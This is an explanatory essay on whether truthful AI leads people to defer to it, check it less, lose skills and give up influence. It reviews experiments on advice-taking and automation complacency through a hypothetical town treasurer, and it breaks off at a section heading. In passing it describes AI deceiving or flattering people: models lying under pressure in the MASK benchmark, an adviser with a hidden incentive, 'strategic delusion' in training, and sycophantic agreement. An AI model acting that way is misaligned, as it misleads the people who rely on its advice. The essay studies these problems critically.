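# Whether truthful, trustworthy AI makes people defer to it and depend on it more

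## The argument and the terms it uses

Research on truthful AI aims to build systems that do not deceive the people who ask them for facts and advice. One worry is that if this research succeeds, people will have good reason to follow AI advice, and may then stop checking it, lose the skills needed to check it, and hand AI more of their decisions. This worry bears on gradual disempowerment, which Jan Kulveit and co-authors described in 2025 as a slow loss of human influence over society, with no sudden seizure of power, as AI takes over the roles that gave people that influence. Truthful AI might slow that loss or speed it up.

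A hypothetical small-town treasurer has used an AI adviser for three years to forecast tax receipts, compare bond offers and draft the budget, and it has never told her anything false. In the first year she rebuilt its forecasts in her own spreadsheet. They always matched, so she stopped. She now signs the budget after a quick read, and when a councillor asks why the town refinanced a loan last spring, she opens the adviser to find out. The town's finances are in good order, but it is unclear whether she has lost something by relying on the adviser, and whether she would have lost less with a worse one.

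### Truthfulness, honesty and what they leave out

In *Truthful AI*, a long proposal for standards on what AI systems may assert, Evans, Cotton-Barratt and colleagues (2021) separated three properties that ordinary speech runs together. For any statement S:

- Truthful: if the system states S, then S is true.
- Honest: if the system states S, then it believes S.
- Undeluded: if the system believes S, then S is true.

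A system that is both honest and undeluded is therefore truthful, but honesty alone does not rule out sincere mistakes. A system that never speaks meets both conditions trivially, so the treasurer's adviser must also be informative for its truthfulness to be useful to her. Because no system is always right, Evans and colleagues call a system "truthful" if it rarely states falsehoods and especially avoids those that AI systems of its day should have recognised as unacceptably likely to be false.

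They preferred truthfulness to honesty as a standard, partly because an outsider can check a statement against the facts without first settling what it means for a machine to believe something. They also wanted to avoid a loophole they call strategic delusion. If training rewards a system both for honesty and for saying a particular false thing, the system can earn both rewards by coming to believe the falsehood. Suppose a bank trained the treasurer's adviser to be honest but also rewarded it whenever a town bought the bank's bonds. The adviser might come to believe that those bonds are the safest on the market, and the town would then overpay even though the adviser could pass a perfect lie detector test.

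Measurements also show that a better-informed model need not be more honest. Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *The MASK Benchmark*, asked language models about the same facts twice, once neutrally to find out what the model believed and once under pressure to say something else, and counted a lie when the two answers conflicted. Across 27 models, the computing power used in training correlated strongly with accurate beliefs (a rank correlation of 0.87) and negatively with honesty (−0.60). Those models date from early 2025 or before, so the scores are out of date, but they are enough to support this point. The test covers only explicit falsehoods and leaves out deception by silence, which is a limit that matters for advisers. According to *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025), honesty has no working definition where researchers cannot tell what a model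 takes to be true.

Calibration is a separate matter. A system is calibrated when its stated confidence matches how often it is right. If the adviser says "70 percent likely" about a hundred forecasts and seventy come true, it is calibrated, although thirty of its guesses failed. If it says "certain" a hundred times and is right ninety-six times, it is nearly always correct but overconfident. *Epistemic Trustworthiness in Generative AI* (2026) makes the same distinction, noting that a system can overstate its certainty about correct outputs, or fabricate an output and properly flag it as unverified. Calibration could reduce excessive deference because, as Evans and colleagues observe, an unconfident claim prompts the listener to look for other evidence. This would seldom happen with an adviser that is usually confident.

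Truthfulness also doesn't imply good aims. Evans and colleagues describe a truthful AI that aims to maximise its principal's bank balance. It could steal from other people's accounts without stating a falsehood. The treasurer's adviser might press for whatever raises the town's cash reserves, while saying only true things about the repairs that the town then puts off. For this reason, "trustworthy" usually covers more than truthfulness. In *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents* (2026), for instance, the term includes competence, falsifiability and virtuous conduct in handling knowledge.

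### Reliance, deference and dependence

Trust is an attitude, a willingness to make oneself vulnerable to another party, whereas reliance is the act of following the advice. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026) makes this distinction. Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025) make essentially the same one in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*, and add that people may rely on a system merely to save time or reduce their workload. Over-reliance means acting on the output when it is wrong, and under-reliance means rejecting it when it is right.

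Deference means adopting the AI's answer because the AI gave it, in place of one's own assessment. Dependence means being unable, or much less able, to do the task or judge the advice without the AI. The treasurer can show any one of the three without the other two:

- *Reliance alone.* The adviser recommends moving the reserve fund to another account. She reads the terms of both accounts, agrees for her own reasons, and moves the money. She acted on the advice, but the judgment was hers and she could have done the work unaided.
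- *Deference alone.* The adviser mentions that a neighbouring town's pension fund is short of money. She believes it because the adviser said so, and does nothing with the information. She could have read the fund's accounts in an afternoon.
- *Dependence alone.* The service is down on the day that the council wants a new forecast. There is no advice to believe or act on, and she finds that she can no longer produce the forecast herself.

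Real cases mix deference and dependence, so studies need rules for telling them apart. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people use language models, counts a user as placing the AI in authority if they say "I trust your judgment over mine", but not if they merely carry out its suggestion. It identifies dependency by distress or trouble functioning when the AI is unavailable. Ibrahim and colleagues likewise separate over-reliance, a failure of judgment in a single instance, from overdependence, a lasting pattern of using the machine's processes in place of one's own judgment and learning. They hold that each can arise without the other.

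Some philosophers use "deference" more broadly. In *Epistemic Deference to AI*, Lange (2025) uses the word both when the AI's output replaces the user's own reasons and when it is added to them as one weighty reason among others. Only the first is deference in the narrower sense above. Even this narrower kind does not necessarily end a person's epistemic autonomy, which means governing one's own beliefs, including deciding whom to trust and being able to revise that decision. A treasurer who chose to trust her adviser, and could tell when to stop, still has epistemic autonomy. Dependence is a greater threat to it because she can lose the ability to tell when to stop trusting the adviser.

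### The benefit from which the argument starts

In their case for truthful AI, Evans and colleagues argue that listeners who believe an AI's falsehood end up wrong, while those who distrust the AI and cannot tell its falsehoods from its truths reject the truths as well. Listeners could verify everything themselves, but that takes a lot of work when the data are hard to obtain, the reasoning is difficult, or there are many statements to check. If AI systems widely kept to high standards of truthfulness, people would be justified in trusting what they say without verifying it, which Evans and colleagues consider a substantial benefit.

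This is a fair description of the treasurer's second and third years. The hours she once spent rebuilding forecasts are now free for other work, but she also practised forecasting in those hours. The acceleration argument takes as given the benefit that Evans and colleagues describe, and is about what she had been gaining from the effort she now saves.

They do consider a related drawback: as trust grows, people will stake more on what AI systems tell them, so an occasional falsehood could do harm on a large scale. They reply that total harm from falsehoods would plausibly still fall, and that people can take extra precautions, such as verification, when the stakes are high. That is a reasonable answer to that problem. But the three drawbacks they weigh for well-made standards are this one, the loss of beneficial falsehoods, and the expense of compliance. They leave out loss of skill, which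 could happen even if AI systems never said anything false. Loss of skill also weakens their remedy, because such precautions require people who can still check.

### The five steps

The acceleration argument runs as follows.

1. **More following.** People rely on an AI more, and defer to it more, when it has proved truthful.
2. **Less checking.** Their checks keep finding nothing, so they check less.
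3. **Less skill.** Work and checking that they no longer do is practice that they no longer get, and the skill fades or never forms.
4. **More decisions handed over.** Being less able to do or judge the work, they pass more decisions to the AI, including decisions of a kind they used to keep.
5. **Less influence.** As this spreads through offices, firms and governments, human choices shape less of what happens.

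No step requires the AI to lie or to want anything. The fourth step also feeds back into the third, since each decision people hand over takes away a chance to practice.

Oberman (2026), in *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel*, gives an everyday version of the argument. Someone asks an assistant for driving directions, finds it usually right and stops checking, and a year later follows the route turn by turn and could not reconstruct it alone. The driver's goals never changed. The most explicit statement of the loop is a 2026 LessWrong forum post, *gradual disempowerment at the scale of one user*, whose author thinks the habit of delegating grows because the advice is good, while a bad assistant would annoy its user enough to keep them sharp. The author put about 80 percent on that loop being real and perhaps 40 percent on its adding up to lasting disempowerment. The second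 figure is lower because of the objection that people have always handed small tasks to maps and calculators and benefited. The author replies that a map takes over only navigation, whereas a general assistant takes over the question of what to do, and that a map's failures are noticeable enough to learn from. The post relies on one person's observation of their own week, and it concerns an assistant trained on users' approval, which is not the same as a truthful one.

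Each step needs its own kind of evidence. To test the first, researchers have to vary how truthful the advice is and observe what people do with it. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), a review of how studies measure reliance, describes a method that records each person's own answer first, then counts the switches from a wrong answer to the AI's correct one. This is better than counting how often people agree with the AI, because a person may have reached the same answer independently. Ten of the studies in the review, or 45 percent, count switches in roughly this way.

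The second step is about monitoring, so the evidence has to show how often people open the source or redo the sum as errors become rarer. Automation complacency means monitoring a system less because it has usually worked. *The safety failures we are not instrumenting* (2026) proposes that satisfactory use keeps increasing reliance, while severe failures are too rare to reduce it again. *When the Machine Is Usually Right*, in Breakthrough Journal, argues that nothing feels wrong, so nothing prompts a review. Both arguments rest on plausibility, and neither shows that checking less is a mistake. The treasurer may have made a sensible choice to offload. Cognitive offloading means using an outside aid to reduce one's own mental work, and it includes using shopping lists as well as AI advisers.

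Deskilling, the third step, means losing a skill, or never acquiring it, because a machine does the work. To measure it, researchers need to test people without the AI, ideally against people who never had one, because good results with the AI don't show whether people have the skill themselves. *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation* (2025) has the right kind of design, since it separates what people gain during a conversation with an AI from how well they judge new misinformation alone. Ibrahim and colleagues concede that losing speed at mental arithmetic is not a great worry, because calculators are reliable and the skill is narrow. They see language models as different, first because the models are not yet reliably correct across the many abilities they may erode, and second because abilities such as critical thinking support so many others. The first reason weakens as AI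 becomes more truthful, so the acceleration argument has to rest mostly on the second.

Testing the fourth step would require records, over months or years, of which decisions people keep and which they hand to AI. Existing research offers little evidence on this. Most studies of reliance use tasks with a verifiable answer, as *LLMs as Oracles* (2026) points out, so they don't cover questions like whether the town should close its library. *I started with a workplace question*, a survey reported on the Effective Altruism Forum, found that people felt confident after only a brief review, deferred to AI outputs and had difficulty working without AI, and that these effects were strongest among daily users. But the answers were self-reported, and the pattern would look the same if people who already found the work hard had taken up AI most eagerly.

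Evidence for the fifth step has to come from institutions and show whether a vote, an objection or a refusal to cooperate still changes the outcome once AI does the work. One treasurer's loss of skill does not settle this, because her council can still overrule the budget if someone on it can read a budget.

### Faster than what?

To say that truthful AI accelerates a loss of influence is to compare it with something, and three comparisons are available.

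Strictly, the argument needs a comparison between the adviser and a less truthful version of the same adviser, because the two differ only in truthfulness. If one figure in twenty were wrong, for example, the treasurer would catch some of the errors and would probably have kept her spreadsheet going, but the town would also act on the errors she missed.

Truthful AI can instead be compared with sycophantic AI, which tends to agree with or flatter the user at the expense of accuracy. Ibrahim and colleagues list sycophancy among the causes of over-reliance because it reinforces what users already believe and discourages critical evaluation. A treasurer whose adviser praised every draft budget might check even less than she does now. Compared with a sycophantic AI, a truthful one could slow the loss.

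With no AI at all, she would do the forecasts herself or pay an accountant, to whom she might also defer.

The three comparisons can have different answers without contradiction. A town deciding whether to buy an AI adviser cares about the comparison with no AI. A developer deciding how to train one cares about the other two, and can accept that complacency is a real danger while still believing that falsehoods should be fixed without waiting for a solution to complacency.

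Evidence about one comparison is easily mistaken for evidence about another. In five experiments, *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) compared people with and without access to AI advice, on questions chosen so that the AI was usually wrong. Access nearly eliminated people's willingness to say "I don't know". When accuracy was not rewarded, people with the AI answered more questions than those without it and got fewer right. Rewarding accuracy helped, but they still said "I don't know" far less often than people who had no AI. In older research on advice, by contrast, people typically move only about a third of the way towards an adviser's view. The experiments are striking evidence about the effect of having AI advice, but they do not show that people follow an AI more because it is truthful. They give some reason to doubt that truthfulness is the main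 cause, because if people follow advice that is usually wrong, the treasurer might have put her spreadsheet away for a worse adviser too.

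## Whether people follow AI advice more when it is more truthful

The acceleration argument begins with the claim that people rely on and defer to an AI more once it has proved truthful. Experiments support this claim when people soon find out whether the advice was right. When they don't find out, they tend to follow both truthful and untruthful advisers from the start, so there is little sign so far that they follow the truthful ones more.

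### How researchers measure advice-taking

Most of the evidence comes from a procedure that psychologists call the judge-advisor system. A participant answers a question alone, often with a rating of how confident they are. The advice then appears, and the participant answers again. When the answers are numbers, researchers can express the effect of the advice as a fraction:

weight on advice = (final answer − first answer) / (advice − first answer)

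Suppose the treasurer forecasts tax receipts of $4.0 million, her adviser forecasts $4.6 million, and she settles on $4.2 million. She has moved $0.2 million across a gap of $0.6 million, so she gave the advice a weight of one third. When people choose between options instead of estimating a number, researchers count how often they switch answers.

Of the 22 studies in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, 20 used this sequence for at least some of their measurements. The review also points out that people who accept all of a very accurate system's advice will score well, although they are merely complying with it, and that this problem gets worse as AI improves. Researchers have to give people some bad advice to learn whether they can tell it from good advice.

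Researchers can easily make advice right or wrong, attach a confidence score to it, or change its tone, but controlling whether an AI believes its own advice is much harder, and almost none have tried. Participants usually couldn't tell the difference, because an honest system that is mistaken and a dishonest one can give the same wrong answer. The experiments therefore test the effect of honesty only indirectly, through its effect on accuracy.

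*DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) comes closer to testing this. Participants received advice from an AI with a hidden incentive, rated the advice, and said whether they planned to act on it. The researchers then disclosed the incentive and asked again. They also measured how much integrity participants thought AI assistants had in general, both before the conversation and after the disclosure. The study can show how people react to learning of an AI's hidden motive, but not what they do when nobody exposes it. It also records only what people plan to do with the advice, which may differ from what they would do.

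### When people can see the adviser's record

Before chatbots, most research on machine advice used systems that produced a number or a simple choice. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) summarises this older work. Several groups, including Yin and colleagues (2019), found that people relied more on a system when they believed it was more accurate. Dietvorst and colleagues (2015) described "algorithm aversion", where people trust a computer less than they rationally should, while Logg and colleagues (2019) described "algorithm appreciation", where people favour the computer's advice. These results are now mainly of historical interest because those systems could not argue with users.

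In experiments by Jones and colleagues, participants answered 30 two-option questions about science, logic and probability, then discussed five of them with a language model for up to five minutes each. The researchers told the model which answer to argue for. In the first four conversations, it argued for the right answer every time, half the time or never, depending on the participant's group. The fifth conversation tested how much this record affected the model's persuasiveness. Only some participants learned the correct answer after each conversation.

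With that feedback, people trusted the consistently right model 67 percent of the time and the consistently wrong one 21 percent. Without it, the consistently right model persuaded people 38 percent of the time and the consistently wrong one 48 percent. The researchers concluded that a good record gave no advantage without feedback. People's reliance was high in the early conversations and fell only when they saw evidence of errors. This suggests revising the first step of the acceleration argument, because a truthful record may mostly preserve trust that people already had.

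The gap between always right and always wrong is also far larger than the gap between any two AI products a town might consider. The first experiment, in which all 123 students received feedback, allows a narrower comparison: the model that had always been right shifted people's confidence more than the one that had been right half the time (p = 0.026). The p-value is the probability of seeing a difference at least this large if there were no real effect, and researchers usually want it below 0.05. The difference in how often the two models persuaded people was above that threshold (p = 0.086).

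Smaller differences in accuracy would be even harder to notice. If an adviser is right 95 percent of the time, someone who checks five answers will find no errors about 77 percent of the time. If it is right 99 percent of the time, they will find none about 95 percent of the time. Telling the two advisers apart reliably would take many more checks, and people busy enough to want an adviser may not make them.

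When a model's first four answers had been right, people still moved towards its fifth answer even if it was false. In one conversation, the model talked a participant out of a correct answer after four rounds of good advice. A track record helped language models more than it helped human advisers, and people trusted the models more to begin with (83 percent against 65 percent).

A model that follows an instruction to argue for a wrong answer may be asserting something it does not believe. These experiments may therefore have varied honesty as well as accuracy, but participants received feedback only on accuracy.

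### When the advice is almost always wrong

If people followed AI only because it had earned their trust, they would follow it much less when its answers were bad. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* tested something close to this. The researchers asked six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*. They chose details that online text seldom mentions so that the language model, Step 3.5 Flash, would make up an answer.

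The table gives the share of responses in which people declined to answer. In the conditions with money at stake, a right answer earned ten cents, a wrong one cost ten cents, and declining cost nothing.

| Study | Participants | How the advice appeared | Declined without AI | Declined with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1a | 314 | Live, on request | 36% | 6% |
| 1b | 310 | Pre-recorded, on request | 44% | 3% |
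| 2, no money at stake | 812 in both halves | Pre-recorded, on request | 17% | 1% |
| 2, money at stake | | | 21% | 2% |
| 3, no money at stake | 843 in both halves | Pre-recorded, on request | 32% | 2% |
| 3, money at stake | | | 41% | 8% |
| 4, no money at stake | 853 in both halves | Automatically | 35% | 1% |
| 4, money at stake | | | 39% | 7% |

When no money was at stake, people without the AI answered correctly 27.5 percent of the time, compared with 9.2 percent for people with it, so the advice must have replaced some answers that people would otherwise have got right. Average confidence, which only Study 2 measured, was 29.6 out of 100 without the AI and 75.9 with it. In Study 3, people asked for advice on an average of 4.5 of the six questions when money was at stake, compared with 5.3 when it wasn't. The researchers expected AI access to weaken the effect of money on people's willingness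 to decline to answer, but found no sign of this in any of the three studies that tested it.

The AI's advice was too poor to justify deferring to it as a tool that was good at the task. However, participants may have learned elsewhere that chatbots answer many factual questions correctly, and so reasonably expected a good answer about a film. The experiments show that people will defer to an AI that has not proved reliable at the task at hand, but they do not rule out that AI's general reliability contributes to this deference.

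The researchers suspect that a fluent, definite answer may make people feel that they know enough to respond. They did not vary fluency, though, and they acknowledge that people may simply trust AI, or may be less reluctant to commit to an answer when one is at hand. They also note that nobody has tested whether the drop in declining to answer is as large when the AI is usually right.

AI advice does not always change what people do. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (2026), 572 people decided how to divide a possible £97 lottery prize between themselves and a malaria charity. Some discussed the decision with ChatGPT, some with another person and some with nobody. They preferred the AI's advice to the human's, but neither changed how they divided the money. This may be because most people already have some view about their own money, whereas someone who has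 no idea what colour a cartoon turtle was has little basis for doubting a confident answer.

### When the advice is always right

An honest adviser that is unsure should sometimes decline to give advice. Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues (2026) tested how people respond when an AI does this in *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance*. They recruited 600 people online and kept 455 after excluding bots and people who failed attention or comprehension checks. They classed the 115 participants who rated their own financial skill highest as experts and the other 340 as non-experts. Participants' actual performance on the early tasks made no detectable difference to how they responded when the AI declined to advise.

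Each participant made eight financial decisions, such as choosing a credit card or investing a retirement account. Every decision had four or five options, two of which were good. Participants chose an option, saw the AI's response, and could then change their choice. One group received advice every time. For the other group, the AI displayed "No advice available" on two decisions chosen at random from the third to the sixth. On the last two decisions, the AI in both groups recommended a good option that the participant had not chosen, and the researchers counted how often people switched to it. All the advice was correct, and participants never learned whether they or the AI had been right.

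| | Accepted advice after constant advice | Accepted advice after some silences | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-rated experts | 38.2% | 53.3% | +15.1 points |
| Everyone else | 73.4% | 68.1% | −5.3 points |

There is statistical evidence that the silences affected experts and non-experts differently (p = 0.016 with control variables and 0.027 without). But the 5.3-point drop among non-experts could easily be due to chance, so it does not show that the silences discouraged them. The rise among experts is less certain than its size suggests. The researchers did not test it separately for the last two decisions, and a rough calculation from their published coefficients gives a p-value of about 0.07.

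The effect on experts looks stronger in a further analysis that also includes earlier decisions, but only those where the expert's first choice was bad. After the first silence, experts in the group with silences accepted 67.2 percent of the advice, compared with 41.4 percent at the same stage among experts who received advice every time (p = 0.013). The analysis includes only 182 answers, so it needs a larger replication.

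On those same decisions, acceptance among experts who received constant advice fell from 56.7 percent to 41.4 percent. The fall was not quite significant (p = 0.082), but under the acceleration argument acceptance should have risen. The AI was right every time, yet the people who thought they knew the subject best seemed to follow it less as they went on. They got no feedback on how good its advice was. Wolczynski and colleagues point out that people in professional practice, too, often wait months or years to learn whether a decision was right.

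Wolczynski and colleagues attribute the fall to the effort of weighing one recommendation after another against one's own judgment. Experts who sometimes received no recommendation reported less of this burden, about 2.1 on a five-point scale compared with 2.6. But the researchers estimate that the reduced burden raised acceptance by about 2.3 percentage points, which leaves most of the 15-point difference unexplained.

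The experiment also provides little evidence about the effect of truthfulness itself, because the researchers kept it constant and varied only how often the AI gave advice and how they described the AI. They told participants whose AI sometimes stayed silent that it gave recommendations only when these would be highly valuable, although its silences were random. An AI might therefore keep more influence over confident users by advising them less often, without becoming more accurate.

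### Tone and expressed confidence

People also respond to how an answer sounds. In *The Decision to Verify*, Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026) gave 199 people six factual questions and a chatbot that was right on half of them. One version of the chatbot answered in a neutral style, and the other gave the same answers in a warm style, with emojis and the opening "Amazing question!" Participants could also search the web.

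When the chatbot was wrong, people agreed with the warm version more often than with the neutral one (p = 0.030). Yazan and colleagues conclude that warmth increases over-reliance. But the estimated effect was almost as large when the chatbot was right (p = 0.057), and it was not significant across all answers together (p = 0.077). If the effect is real, warmth probably makes people somewhat more likely to agree with the chatbot whether or not it is right. Participants also rated the neutral chatbot as fairly warm, so the experiment compared a fairly warm chatbot with a warmer one.

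Expressed uncertainty should do better, since a calibrated AI would sound unsure mainly when it is likely to be wrong. Several experiments give this idea some support. *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?* (2025) cites Kim and colleagues (2024) and others as evidence that people adjust their reliance to how confident a model appears, and that reliable expressions of uncertainty can make people more accurate. Kim and colleagues tested phrases such as "I'm not sure, but..." on medical questions. Such phrases can reduce over-reliance, but, as Yazan and colleagues note, people with the AI in that experiment were still less accurate overall than people without it.

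Other results suggest that people treat uncertainty as a reason to accept less advice overall. *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026) reviews research in which hedging made people less confident and less likely to accept answers, but no more accurate. It also describes an experiment by Zhang and colleagues in which people did sort the advice sensibly, accepting more of it when the AI displayed high confidence. Their decisions were no better, because the cases where the AI was unsure were also hard for people. A warning that the treasurer's adviser is unsure about a bond offer helps her only if she can assess the offer some other way.

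The way an AI's uncertainty is displayed also affects how people respond to it. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026) compared several displays in a large experiment. When the display marked uncertainty about individual words or word fragments, people agreed with the AI more. When it marked uncertainty about the relations that the answer asserted, people clicked fewer links and searched the web less, apparently because they relied on the AI's account of its own uncertainty. This complicates Evans and colleagues' hope that an unconfident claim will lead the listener to look for other evidence. Citations can backfire in a similar way. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026) points to some experiments in which access to sources could help people spot wrong answers, and to others in which citations raised trust even when they gave the answer little support.

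### How closely reliance follows the truth

People may follow a more truthful adviser more often overall, or they may follow any given adviser more often when it is right. The acceleration argument depends only on the first effect, but the two are connected because people who can spot individual errors can also work out which adviser makes fewer of them.

In the experiment by Yazan and colleagues, the odds that a participant agreed with the chatbot were about three times as high when it was right as when it was wrong. Participants could therefore tell right answers from wrong ones to some extent, though they had a search engine to help them. They agreed more with both right and wrong answers if they trusted chatbots more in general or thought the question was easy for the chatbot. Thinking the question was easy for the chatbot predicted agreement more strongly than whether the chatbot was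 right. But participants gave this opinion after answering, so some may have formed it to fit the answer they had chosen.

Jones and colleagues found that truth made less difference to how persuasive AI was. Their language models were more persuasive when arguing for the truth only if participants were already very confident in their own answers. Otherwise, true and false arguments were about equally persuasive. Flattery was the tactic most closely associated with successful persuasion, and people who enjoy effortful thinking were the most resistant.

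People therefore seem to rely on AI more when it is right if they can judge its accuracy independently, through their own knowledge, a source they can check or an outcome they can observe. According to the later steps of the acceleration argument, people will lose this ability. If they check less and their skills fade, their reliance will depend less on whether the AI is right, and they could keep trusting it after it becomes less truthful.

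The treasurer had this kind of access at first. She checked each forecast against her spreadsheet, and later against the year's tax receipts. The first step of the argument probably holds for her on forecasts, because an adviser with visible errors would have lost some of her trust, while a truthful one kept it. The decision to refinance the loan is different, because she will never see how the town would have done under the old terms. On decisions like that one, she might defer just as much to a worse adviser, and its mistakes would hurt the town.

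## Why people check less when errors are rare

As an adviser's errors become rarer, each check is less likely to find one but takes as much work as before. Checking less in response (automation complacency) is often a sensible choice that leaves people better off. It is dangerous when the rare errors are very harmful, because someone can use an adviser for years without meeting one. Experiments also suggest that people sometimes stop watching a system before its record justifies doing so.

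### When a check is worth its cost

Suppose an adviser is wrong with probability p, a check catches a wrong answer with probability d, acting on a wrong answer costs L, and a check costs c. Someone who never checks loses p × L per answer on average. Someone who always checks pays c each time and still suffers the errors that the check misses, so the average cost is c + p × (1 − d) × L. The second figure is lower than the first when

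p × d × L > c

Checking is worthwhile when the error rate, multiplied by the chance of catching an error and by the loss an uncaught error would cause, outweighs the effort of checking.

Suppose a wrong answer costs the treasurer's town 100, a check costs 5, and she catches 80 percent of wrong answers when she checks. Checking then breaks even at an error rate of 5 / (0.8 × 100), or 6.25 percent.

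| Adviser's error rate | Cost per answer, unchecked | Cost per answer, checked | Errors acted on per 100 answers if she chooses the cheaper option |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10 | 7 | 2 |
| 5% | 5 | 6 | 5 |
| 1% | 1 | 5.2 | 1 |

She should check the adviser that is wrong 10 percent of the time. Checking the one that is wrong 1 percent of the time would cost more than five times as much as accepting its errors. Switching to the second adviser cuts the total cost from 7 to 1, and the town acts on fewer errors even though she has stopped checking.

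In the middle row, the town acts on more errors with an adviser that is wrong 5 percent of the time than with one that is wrong 10 percent of the time, because she stops checking and no longer catches any. The total cost still falls from 7 to 5, since the checking she avoids outweighs the extra errors. But the losses from errors fall on the town rather than on her, the person who does the checking. If she felt only a tenth of each loss, her break-even error rate would be 62.5 percent, and she would stop checking at error rates where the town would still want her to check.

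Checking can also do harm, which the formula leaves out, because people sometimes overrule correct advice. Suppose she rejects 2 percent of correct answers, and each such mistake also costs 100. Then even a free check would make things worse once the adviser's error rate fell below about 2.4 percent.

### When one error can be ruinous

Now suppose that one answer in 1,000 is wrong and that acting on a wrong answer costs 100,000. For example, the adviser might misread a clause in a bond contract that lets the lender demand full repayment immediately. Checking is worthwhile because it reduces the average cost per answer from 100 to 25, which is 5 for the check plus 20 for the errors it misses.

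Most users would have no way to learn this from experience. The chance of getting through 200 answers without such an error is 0.999 to the power of 200, or about 82 percent. If those users judge by their perfect record, they will see no reason to keep checking. Yet checking every answer would have cut the expected cost of those 200 uses from 20,000 to 5,000.

A longer record would hardly help. Two hundred correct answers in a row are enough to rule out, with 95 percent confidence, an error rate above about 1.5 percent. That is low enough to justify giving up checks when an error costs 100. When an error costs 100,000, the break-even rate is one in 16,000, and she would need about 48,000 consecutive correct answers to be as confident that the adviser's error rate is below it. She has to learn about the stakes another way, such as by reading the contract or hearing what happened to another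 town.

Once she stops checking, she stops finding out how often the adviser is wrong. If its developer replaces the underlying model, her record describes a system she no longer uses. Checking one ordinary answer in twenty would cost an average of only 0.25 per answer and would give her some chance of noticing if the adviser got worse.

### The monitoring left to people

Researchers worried about how well people monitor reliable machines long before language models existed. Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, described process plants and aircraft, where designers automated whatever they could and left human operators to watch for failures. She cited research showing that even highly motivated people cannot keep effective visual attention for more than about half an hour on a display where very little happens. An alarm can detect failures, but then somebody has to notice if the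 alarm stops working, and operators monitor equipment poorly after it has worked acceptably for a long time. Making them keep a log does not solve this, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

If Bainbridge was right, the catch rate in the formula falls as errors become rarer, which makes checking for ordinary errors even less worthwhile. If the treasurer caught only 40 percent of errors, her break-even rate would double to 12.5 percent. In the bond example, though, even an inattentive reading of the contract would be worthwhile unless her catch rate fell below 5 percent.

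Bainbridge also thought the job made little sense. Companies install an automatic system because it makes better decisions than the operator, then ask the operator to check those decisions. The operator cannot repeat the computer's work in real time, so he or she can judge only whether the results look acceptable. The treasurer has the same difficulty when her spreadsheet disagrees with an adviser that uses far more data, since the mistake could easily be hers.

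She recommended that automatic systems fail obviously. A language model that words its wrong answers as smoothly as its right ones does not. She also recommended that where people must monitor a computer's decisions in detail, the computer should use methods and a speed that they can follow, even if this is less efficient. But she opposed adding artificial failures to keep operators alert, because they would then distrust the system. She cited a study by Ephrath (1980) in which a computer aid made performance worse because the operators still made the decisions themselves and checking the computer added to their work.

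### What happened in flight simulators

Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993), in *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, ran two experiments with 40 people on a computer flight simulation and presented the results as the first empirical evidence that complacency harms performance. Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues (1992) had already described in detail an experiment of the same kind with 24 adults, in *Adaptive Automation and Human Performance*.

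Participants kept a target centred with a joystick and moved fuel between tanks, while the computer monitored four gauges and corrected the faults it detected. Sixteen faults occurred in every ten minutes. Participants had to catch the ones the computer missed by watching the gauges themselves, because a green "OK" light stayed on during a miss. For one group, the computer caught either 14 of the 16 faults or 9 of them throughout. For the other group, it alternated between these two levels every ten minutes.

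Both groups started out about equally good at catching faults the automation missed. The group with changing reliability was soon catching more than 80 percent of them, while the detection rate in the group with constant reliability stayed low. The difference was statistically significant from the second ten-minute block onwards. When the researchers switched the automation off for the last 20 minutes, the constant group improved but never caught up with the other group.

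This supports the acceleration argument less than it first appears to. Within the constant group, people whose computer missed 7 of 16 faults did not perform significantly differently from those whose computer missed only 2. People seem to have become less watchful because the computer's reliability stayed the same throughout, not because its errors were rare. However, with so few participants, the researchers could easily have missed a moderate effect of reliability.

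Bailey and Scerbo (2007), in *Automation-induced complacency for monitoring highly reliable systems*, studied a situation closer to that of someone with a very accurate adviser. In two studies, participants flew a simulated aircraft by hand while watching several displays for failures. The researchers also tested whether people could detect an automation failure that occurred only once in three sessions. As reliability increased, trust rose and monitoring got worse. Realistic levels of reliability severely impaired monitoring, which worsened further as people gained experience with the system and was also poorer when the monitoring task was harder. Bailey's (2004) dissertation, *The Effects of Operator Trust, Complacency Potential, and Task Complexity*, also found that people who reported trusting automation more and using it more often monitored less well overall. This is a correlation,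 so it cannot show that trust caused the poorer monitoring.

### Whether "complacency" is the right word

A person can miss a fault without being complacent. The coding manual for NASA's aviation incident reports, which Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues quote, defines complacency partly as "an unjustified assumption of satisfactory system state". Someone who checks the gauges exactly as often as is worthwhile will still miss some faults, and may be justified in assuming that all is well between checks. To call someone complacent, researchers would need to show that the person checked less often than was worthwhile. They can't judge that from detection rates alone, because they also need to know how much catching each fault is worth and how much other work suffers when attention goes to checking.

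The flight simulator results are mixed. Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh found that people detected the computer's misses very efficiently when watching the gauges was their only task, whether or not the computer's reliability varied. This fits the formula, because glancing at a gauge takes almost no effort when there is nothing else to do. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, a review of this research, also gives attention the central role.

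But the 1992 experiment found no significant differences in steering or fuel management, where people in the constant group should have done better if neglecting the gauges had been worthwhile. Their neglect therefore looks more like a mistake than sensible sampling, particularly for those whose computer missed 7 of every 16 faults. The researchers may have encouraged it, though, by telling participants to concentrate on the other two tasks as well as to supervise the automation.

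### Recruiters with better and worse AI

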